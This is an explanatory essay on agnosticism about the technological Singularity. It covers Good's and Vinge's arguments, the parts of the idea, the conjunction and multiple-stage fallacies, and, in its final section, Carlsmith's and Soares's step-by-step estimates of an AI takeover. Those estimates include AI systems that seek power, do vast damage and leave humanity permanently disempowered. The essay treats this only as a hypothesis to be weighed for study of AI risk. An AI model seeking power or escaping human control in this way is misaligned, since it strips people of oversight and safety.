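# Agnosticism about the Singularity: whether any specific scenario can be expected, and whether anyone can foresee it

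## What a Singularity scenario claims and what an agnostic holds

The technological Singularity is a proposed transition in which machines more intelligent than humans change the world faster and further than any earlier technology has. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would design even more intelligent machines. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics to describe the result. For years most of the discussion took place outside universities, in popular books, workshops and internet forums. By 2025 the heads of large AI companies were using the word in public.

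Unlike most people who write about the Singularity, agnostics neither expect it nor dismiss it. They hold that parts of it may happen and others may not, that every detailed account of it is improbable, and that nobody can reliably foresee such developments. In the best-known recent statement of this position, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) called it "radical agnosticism."

### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

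Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), sets out a theory of how the brain works and how engineers might use it to build a thinking machine. People remember it for a short passage that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes at the start of *The Singularity* (2010). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

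Chalmers explains why the process should repeat, which Good does not spell out. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the second would be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

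Chalmers also rewrites the argument as three premises: AI will reach human level before long, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. Superintelligence here means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of interest or deliberate efforts to stop the process. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. This timetable is looser than those of Good, who predicted the machine by 2000, and Vinge, who gave the years 2005 to 2030.

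More recent writers describe the loop in terms of AI companies' research. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, and years of advances happen within months. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system.

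In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) considered how Good's runaway would affect the world. The essay lists four ways to get an intelligence greater than ours: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, a link between person and machine close enough to make the person superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge expected faster progress by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that ran such experiments far faster than humans do would outpace them by a similar margin. Vinge called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

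Vinge thought the Singularity was almost unavoidable if it was possible, because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, and a country that bans one only lets someone else get it first. He acknowledged that the Singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if nobody manages to automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware progress would level off before machines became intelligent enough to cause it.

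Good and Vinge were both much surer of the event than of its details. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge went further in a 1983 magazine piece. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, he held that the technical process that would bring about the Singularity could not yet be predicted, and that this was "not important". So some agnosticism about the details has been part of the idea from the beginning, and its founders saw no conflict between that and believing in the event.

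### From the general idea to a specific scenario

A Singularity scenario is a specific account of what happens in the transition, in what order, how fast and with what result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's is probably the most famous. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his prediction that an AI will do everything any human can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) summarises two other well-known scenarios from former OpenAI researchers. In "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence in 2027. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", it does so by the end of the decade.

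Someone who holds only the general idea claims much less, which makes the claim hard to check. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing returns.) In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). That December, he said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, the December statement contradicts the July one. But *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) points out that the Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so no observation could have shown any of the three statements to be false. Kurzweil's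 forecast for 2029, by contrast, will be wrong if that year ends and people can still do things that no AI can.

Many scenarios fit under the general idea. As a rough count, combining Vinge's four routes with three possible durations for the runaway (hours, months or decades) and four possible results gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 scenarios. Vinge's essay mentions all four results in some form: humans die out, humans live on at the mercy of machines, machines serve humans, or humans become superhuman themselves. There would be many more scenarios if each came in versions with different dates.

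### Four attitudes

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain exactly as likely as no rain. In 2010, Chalmers reported a credence of "somewhere over one-half" that human-level AI would exist before 2100.

People take at least four different attitudes to the Singularity, and they are easy to confuse. Here is the sort of thing that someone with each attitude might say:

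- Belief: "AI will match us at everything by 2029, and by 2045 we will have merged with it."
- Denial: "There won't be a Singularity, because progress in AI will level off as progress in every other technology has."
- Agnosticism about every specific scenario: "Something like a Singularity may well happen, but I wouldn't count on anybody's story of how it will go."
- Unknowability in principle: "No amount of evidence could tell us what comes after superintelligence, because we would have to be superintelligent ourselves to work it out."

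The last two sound alike, but evidence affects them differently. An ordinary agnostic thinks that present evidence is too weak, and should change their mind if forecasters began to get such things right or if one scenario started to come true step by step. Someone who thinks the future beyond superintelligence is unknowable in principle has no reason to change their mind in either case. Some definitions of the Singularity include this stronger claim. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee" as one of the term's four elements. On that definition, anyone who believes in the Singularity has to be agnostic about its outcome. Agnosticism is therefore worth arguing about only if the definition leaves open whether the outcome can be foreseen.

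Agnosticism also fits poorly into either of the two usual camps. Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable, and weak ones as likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but forecast slower growth. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, or at least that shorter-range ones deserve priority. An agnostic shares the strong skeptics' distrust of forecasts, but this distrust is no reason to doubt AI, because if nobody can predict technology decades ahead, nobody can predict that AI will stall.

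For the same reason, an agnostic can think a Singularity of some kind quite likely. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that one of the 48 scenarios above will come about. Spread evenly, that gives each scenario a probability of 0.0125, or one in eighty. This person can consistently think a Singularity more likely than not and every particular version of it very unlikely. The spread need not be even. Evidence for one route or result would shift credence towards it, so the agnostic has to argue that nobody has much evidence of that sort. The probability also depends on how detailed the scenario is. "A computer becomes superintelligent and humans survive" covers nine of the 48 scenarios, so on the even spread its probability is about 11 percent. An agnostic who calls every specific scenario improbable therefore has to say roughly how much detail makes a scenario specific.

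How high could a sensible credence in the general idea be? Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, breaks Vinge's account into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years; those computers quickly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence; and the world changes beyond recognition. Each step requires the one before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of three numbers:

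p(Singularity) = p(human-level AI) × p(rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI) × p(transformation, given rapid self-improvement)

Nielsen argues only for limits on the probabilities, not for particular values. Holding a credence of 0.01 or 0.99 in human-level AI would require a deep insight into how thought works, which nobody had when Nielsen wrote, around 2010. If each of the first two factors is between 0.1 and 0.9 and the last is between 0.2 and 0.9, the product is between 0.2 percent and just over 70 percent. More moderate inputs give roughly 1 to 50 percent. The limits are Nielsen's own judgement, and one reader replied under the essay that an honest range might run from 0.0001 percent to 99 percent, "in other words, 'maybe it will happen, maybe it won't'". Even so, the calculation shows that a wide range of probabilities lies between belief and denial.

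Some well-informed AI researchers seem to accept the general idea of a Singularity without settling on a scenario. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. The participants broadly agreed on the path up to the point where AI systems develop AI on their own, but their predictions diverged after that. Sixteen of the transcripts contain doubts, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive. One participant, a research scientist at a leading AI company, defended the word "singularity" and then said of life after it, "I just, like, can't see what it looks like". The sample was not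 random and probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because the interviewers found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on intelligence explosions. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how common this attitude is.

### The agnostic's argument

Agnostics rarely write out their reasoning in full. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A Singularity consists of parts that can come separately.
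2. A detailed scenario needs many of those parts to come in one particular way, so it is improbable.
3. Nobody can foresee what minds greater than ours will do, or inventions that nobody has made yet.
4. Forecasters have a poor record with developments of this kind.
5. Nobody can justify a probability for such an event.

So nobody should expect any specific scenario, or rely on one.

Expecting a scenario means thinking it more likely than not, while relying on it means making plans that fail if it doesn't happen. Someone might rely on a scenario without expecting it, for instance by betting their savings on an unlikely outcome. The agnostic advises against both expecting a scenario and relying on one.

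The following sections test each premise separately, because any one can fail without the others, and the conclusion may survive even if some do. Premises 1 and 2 concern the number of things a scenario has to get right, and they would apply even to a gifted forecaster. Premise 4 is a matter of historical record. An agnostic could rely on premises 1, 2 and 4 and give up premise 3, granting that people can foresee a certain amount about superior minds. Somebody who holds that the future is unknowable in principle can't give up premise 3, because that view depends on it.

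The argument also has an internal difficulty. Premise 2 is that detailed scenarios are improbable, but according to premise 5, nobody can justify a probability for an event of this kind. Read strictly, premise 5 means the agnostic cannot justify calling a scenario "improbable". The agnostic can still say that a scenario with ten parts cannot be more likely than any one of them, whatever the right probabilities are and even if there are none. But a scenario can be less likely than every one of its parts and still be likely. To justify not expecting the scenario, the agnostic has to show that one part can occur without the others and that some of the parts are far from certain.

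## The parts of the Singularity idea and how they can come apart

The agnostic's argument starts from the premise that a Singularity consists of parts, some of which could occur without the others. People who had read Vinge's essay began naming those parts in the 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. In 1998 he therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments under the same title.

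### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comment separates three claims that people make under the one name:

- Verticality: technological progress becomes so fast that a graph of it looks almost vertical.
- Superintelligence: minds far more intelligent than humans come into existence.
- Unpredictability: nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards.

Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, but could not tell whether Vinge's definition required all three. Suppose progress goes vertical and superintelligence arrives, but people had foreseen the result fairly well. Did a Singularity happen? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question. It is not a verbal question which of the claims come true, and leaving out one at a time gives three quite different worlds:

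- Without unpredictability, the world changes extremely fast, but in ways that people could have worked out in advance. Bostrom thought this quite possible, because a superintelligence would probably have the values its makers gave it, and those values would shape the world.
- Without verticality, minds greater than ours exist and people can't follow their thinking, but cities, laws and industries still take decades to change.
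- Without superintelligence, some other technology causes the upheaval. Bostrom considered nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things molecule by molecule.

Bostrom doubted that nanotechnology alone would be enough for verticality. He expected progress to be very fast by today's standards, but thought complicated products would remain so hard to design that nanotechnology would take several years to replace most other manufacturing. Vinge agreed, and expected progress without superintelligence to level off as tools and design problems became too complex for people. So the three claims aren't independent, and verticality seems to depend on superintelligence much more than the reverse.

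In the same replies, Vinge reduced the Singularity to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible after a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He called verticality just "a plausible side effect". He also noticed that most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that machines could ever match humans, while Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that and disputed the claim of unpredictability.

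In his comment, Michael Nielsen adds dominance to Bostrom's list of parts. Superintelligent machines might not want to run human affairs, or might occupy some niche that people don't use. Humans and bacteria could each reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. Vinge found coexistence plausible and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could travel faster, though "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck here with us.

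### More's surge

Max More, another of the commentators, accepted superintelligence but rejected verticality. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which change would speed up a great deal but without a sudden break.

More had no doubt that AI would reach human level, but saw no reason why it should then improve itself quickly. Speeding up a human-level mind is easy, but it doesn't make it more intelligent. Vinge himself had written that a very fast dog still can't play chess. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, yet they haven't managed to raise it. He thought the next big improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

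Even if a great leap in intelligence came suddenly, More expected the world to respond slowly. A superintelligence would need money to do anything on a large scale, and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work more slowly than it does. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Unless advanced robots or nanotechnology already existed, it would also have to wait while others built things. He compared this delay with the one that followed the arrival of office computers, which businesses used for decades before productivity noticeably improved, because firms had to reorganise their work first.

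More conceded that the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, and that one or a few would hardly affect growth. This matters more now than it did in 1998, because a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as it has chips for. But extra copies don't make crops grow or concrete set faster. More's argument therefore applies best to changes in the physical world, and much less to work done mostly on computers, including much AI research.

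Vinge gave two replies to arguments of this kind. The first was that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on the people left behind. The second, an analogy with evolution from the 1993 essay, was that machines that run simulations faster than human brains can should speed up progress again. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was not persuaded. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might have superhuman AI and an unimaginable world in a billion years, but Vinge's radical claim was that all this would take only a few years after such AI appeared. If the analogy means that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, it fits history badly. Progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster, and the vast increase in computer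 speed during the twentieth century barely affected growth.

Hanson's evidence about computers is weak because for most of that century no computer could do the kind of thinking that progress depends on, so a faster one made little difference. But this isn't evidence for Vinge's timetable.

In 1998, More contrasted a surge with the Singularity. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* later lists a surge as one of several kinds of Singularity, alongside a version in which runaway AI leaves humans behind.

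### The scenario matrix and Sandberg's survey

Mitchell Porter, also a commentator in 1998, proposed keeping track of the combinations by collecting all the Singularity scenarios, including those in which no Singularity happens, and finding the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes a question with its own axis in a "scenario matrix". Each cell represents one set of answers, and an empty cell represents a scenario that nobody has developed yet. With Bostrom's three claims as yes-or-no questions, the matrix has 8 cells. The claims are all true in one cell, all false in another, and mixed in the other six. Adding Nielsen's question about dominance doubles the total to 16, though some of those cells make little sense because a superintelligence must exist to dominate the world.

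Vinge liked the method, and thought that comparing scenarios could show people what symptoms to watch for. In one scenario, human-level AI never arrives because of "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a half-serious principle that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every tenfold increase in power adds the same amount. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Vinge proposed watching how people build very large systems. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods more like biology, he thought a Singularity was likely. By that test, today's large language models count in Vinge's favour, because developers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. However, the test bears mainly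 on whether superintelligence will arrive, and hardly at all on how fast the world would change afterwards.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) gives the longest list of parts, with nine meanings of the term: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon (a point beyond which useful prediction is impossible), a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, an inflexion point and infinite progress. Writers often combine elements that, in Sandberg's words, "likely (but not necessarily) occur in parallel". Some of the nine can't occur together. An inflexion point is where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, whereas infinite progress requires the rate of progress to rise without limit. Sandberg, crediting Bostrom, puts the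 main meanings into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. LessWrong reports a similar division by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who assigns the three to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively.

The survey also contains mathematical models in which one part appears without another. In the simplest, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, so machines eventually become superintelligent without any acceleration. A model of city growth includes acceleration but no AI. Bigger cities produce more wealth and innovation per head, so growth becomes faster than exponential until resources run short.

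Other models concern feedback. A common form is

dX/dt = gX^φ

where X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is less than 1, knowledge still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. If φ is greater than 1, the equation makes knowledge infinite on a definite date. Sandberg doesn't take that literally, and reads it as a sign that something left out of the model will take over before then. But it does mean that a small change in φ separates steady growth from an explosion.

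Timing can be just as sensitive to a model's assumptions. In a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, machines of near-human ability join the computer science community and help make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys more machines. At one level of spending, growth explodes between four and five years after such machines appear. At a tenth of that level it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21.

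Sandberg warned that long-run data on population and technology can do little to confirm or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to develop from an existing trend. So evidence for accelerating change, such as Kurzweil's graphs, isn't automatically evidence for the other parts.

### Doubting only the growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, shows how someone can reject one part and leave the rest alone. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human level. The target is the claim that AI will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is denial and not agnosticism: Thorstad thinks the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". He gives five reasons:

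- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s to less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because spending and staff grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.
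- One bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can run faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster.
- Resources and physical laws set limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

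The last point is close to Vinge's Counterpoint, but it is supported by data. Thorstad adds that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

Thorstad also gives an example of a fast trend that stopped. In a famous 1960 model fitted to accelerating population growth, the number of people became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, the date given in the paper's title. But population growth slowed after about 1970, and the date has now passed.

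Chalmers's argument needs each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he points to Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and helped to produce the computer, where an average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also depends on treating intelligence and skill at design as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer.

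These arguments are strong against intelligence growing a thousandfold in a year and a half, which Thorstad cites as the result of one of Bostrom's later models. They are weaker against a shorter burst. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Progress can also continue at the same pace as ideas get harder to find if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, as it did for decades with Moore's law. If AI systems themselves supply the effort, then φ depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, and showing that the problems get harder isn't enough to settle that.

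### The parts in late 2026

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people who work on AI expect three things within a few years. First, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, which will greatly speed up AI progress. Second, this faster progress will quickly produce superintelligence. Third, superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. This way of dividing the idea leaves out unpredictability and splits Bostrom's verticality into two claims, one about how fast AI improves and the other about how fast the world changes.

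Williams then separates direction from speed and scale. A sceptic might think that self-improvement will be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual. Williams has a lot of sympathy for these views, but points out that the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction. They are also not conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts may be right about speed too. An agnostic should be equally clear about what is in doubt. Being unsure whether AI will ever speed up AI research is different from being unsure how much it will, and by late 2026 the first position was much harder to defend.

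Williams cites a November assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. Most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself.

Thorstad invited defenders of the Singularity to name a plausible measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. Williams mentions one, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled humans need for them. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three to four months since 2024, so its growth has been faster than exponential so far. However, the measure covers only certain software tasks, and companies were spending more and more on AI during the same years, so the trend could slow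 if spending slowed.

These measurements cover AI research and software, not how fast the rest of the world is changing. Economic growth would look much the same at this stage under More's surge or a rapid transformation, because even people who expect the transformation think it will begin only after superintelligence arrives. Ordinary growth would be evidence against a rapid transformation only if it continued for years after AI came to outperform people at nearly everything.

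### Does one part bring the next?

Someone who expects a Singularity can grant that its parts are distinct but argue that each tends to cause the next. On this view, AI that does research leads to better AI, better AI becomes superintelligence, and superintelligence invents the technologies that transform the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Bostrom thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead fairly soon to the other.

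Hanson, who had objected to Vinge's timetable, gave one of the better arguments for a link of this kind. In his economic model, as Sandberg describes it, machines at first only help human workers, but later become cheap enough to replace them. The economy then doubles in months instead of years, because factories can make more machines whenever there is demand, while people take years to grow up. The model assumes that computer technology improves faster than other technology, and it requires machines that are good enough and cheap to copy. It doesn't require progress to speed up as the economy grows, or machines to be more intelligent than people.

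These links do not all add equally to the odds. METR found direct evidence for the link between automated research and faster AI progress when it measured some acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. Faster progress leads to superintelligence only if the returns to research hold up for a long time, which Thorstad disputes. Thorstad's bottlenecks would still allow the pace of progress to double. The delays More described stand between superintelligence and a transformed world, and nobody has been able to measure them because no superintelligence exists. Vinge thought unpredictability would follow from superintelligence, but he was most willing to defend a mild version, in which progress becomes harder, but not impossible, to understand.

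An agnostic who treats the parts as independent is therefore making a mistake. News that AI is speeding up AI research at a big company should raise credence in superintelligence somewhat, and the cells of Porter's matrix are not all equally likely. Conversely, if the returns to AI research fell sharply, the later parts would become less likely because they would lose their main expected cause.

The causal links also leave out most of what a specific scenario adds to the general idea. Sandberg notes that a takeoff could happen in one small group or across the whole economy, and at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Automated research could lead to rapid growth in any of those cases. The links therefore support the general idea much better than a scenario like "AI 2027", which also depends on a particular year.

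## Why a detailed scenario is less likely than its parts

Two things can't both happen unless each of them happens, so the probability of both is never greater than the probability of either one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Under the conjunction rule, a scenario is at most as likely as its least likely part, and usually much less likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a probability of 80 percent, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the others. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent, so it is about twice as likely to fail as to come true even though each step is likely.

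*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) points out that the rule holds whether or not the events are independent. It also holds in theories that measure belief with upper and lower probabilities instead of single numbers.

### Why detail is convincing

Tversky and Kahneman's main finding was that people often break the rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85 percent chose it. Doctors made the same kind of mistake when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction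 fallacy.

In July 1982, they also asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a possible cause more than tripled the average estimate, although it excluded every suspension that happened without an invasion.

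Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both occur. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate for the whole story.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Another possible explanation is that the mention of Poland alerted one group to a danger that the other had overlooked. The second group would then have rated the bare outcome too low because they couldn't think of anything that would cause it. The Linda experiment shows that people do break the rule when they see both statements side by side, but the Istanbul results fit either explanation. If detail inflates estimates, people will find scenarios like "AI 2027" too believable, but if people underrate outcomes they can't picture, they will underrate the chance of a Singularity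 until somebody gives them a scenario.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the finding to futurism in *Burdensome Details* and warned about "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". Each added detail can make such a history more vivid but can only lower the probability that all of it is true.

### Steps that depend on each other

The 33 percent figure applies only to independent steps, and the parts of a Singularity aren't independent. Each probability after the first therefore has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, as in Nielsen's three-step formula.

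Suppose the first of five steps still has a probability of 80 percent, but each success makes the rest more likely, so the later steps have conditional probabilities of 90, 95, 95 and 95 percent. The product is about 62 percent. A scenario that seemed unlikely is now more likely than not, with the same number of steps. This is consistent with the conjunction rule, because 62 percent is still below the first step's 80 percent.

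A scenario's probability depends on how likely each part would be if the earlier parts had come true, so an agnostic can't show that a scenario is improbable just by counting its parts.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Imagining that the earlier steps have come true is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The multiple stage fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 64, and Silver put Trump's chance of nomination at 2 percent. By the following March Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's numbers, his chance of passing the last two should have been 25 percent, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

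Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for estimates of this kind. People judge the later stages by how things look today, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have gone well. They forget that there may be several ways to reach the outcome, so some stages may not be necessary. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent because these seem overconfident, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

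An outcome with a true probability of 50 percent illustrates the last mistake. If you split it into six steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 89 percent to give the right answer. With twenty steps, each needs nearly 97 percent. A cautious person who never gives a step more than 80 percent will get at most 26 percent from the six steps and about 1 percent from the twenty, even though the outcome's true probability is still 50 percent.

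Silver's 2 percent may not have been a bad estimate in August 2015. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes this, since Trump's success surprised many people, and locates the error in the claim that Trump, after winning four stages, would still face even odds at each remaining one. A single election also can't show how common the mistake is, as the programmer Jeff Kaufman pointed out in a reply. Kaufman had estimated the odds of success for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman wrote that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

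### Carlsmith's six steps

The same dispute arose over one of the most careful estimates of AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems they can't control, and that this will destroy humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith, a philosopher, splits this outcome into six steps and estimates the probability of each, given the earlier ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and offered rough probabilities for the same steps.

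| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
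| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He also tried high and low values for the steps, which gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

Soares argues that multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps tends to produce low answers whatever the subject. Somebody who wants to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give each one a probability near one half, so the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ. For six steps this is about 1.5 percent and for three it is 12.5 percent, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares adds that if the first few steps on somebody's list happen, that person probably understood something about the future, so the later steps should become much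 more likely.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. In the appendix to his paper, he shortens the argument to three steps, which again give about 5 percent, and reverses it to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 95 percent. Neither version is much of a test, because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent with each other, and in the reversed argument humanity escapes if any one step fails. Soares wanted an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. For example, suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If their probabilities are 50, 75 and 60 percent, humanity has a 22.5 percent chance of surviving.

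Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without all three. He also argued that some predictions do need many separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties. Carlsmith thought that at least two of the uncertainties in his argument, how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, were largely unrelated.

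Little of the gap between 5 and 69 percent comes from the method. Soares's own answer was 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six, so splitting the argument further lowered it by only eight points. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth steps. Putting Soares's numbers for those two into Carlsmith's list raises the total from 5 to about 27 percent. Soares would say that Carlsmith's estimates of 40 percent for each of these steps are themselves a result of excessive caution, but Carlsmith gives reasons for them. For the fifth step, he thinks a disaster costing a trillion dollars might make governments act in time, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. Soares thinks that an AI able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone, and that governments would waste the warning anyway. This disagreement is about AI and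 governments, so no rule about the number of steps can settle it.

Carlsmith's reply also shows that dependence can lower a probability. If early disasters make people more careful, each one makes the next step less likely.

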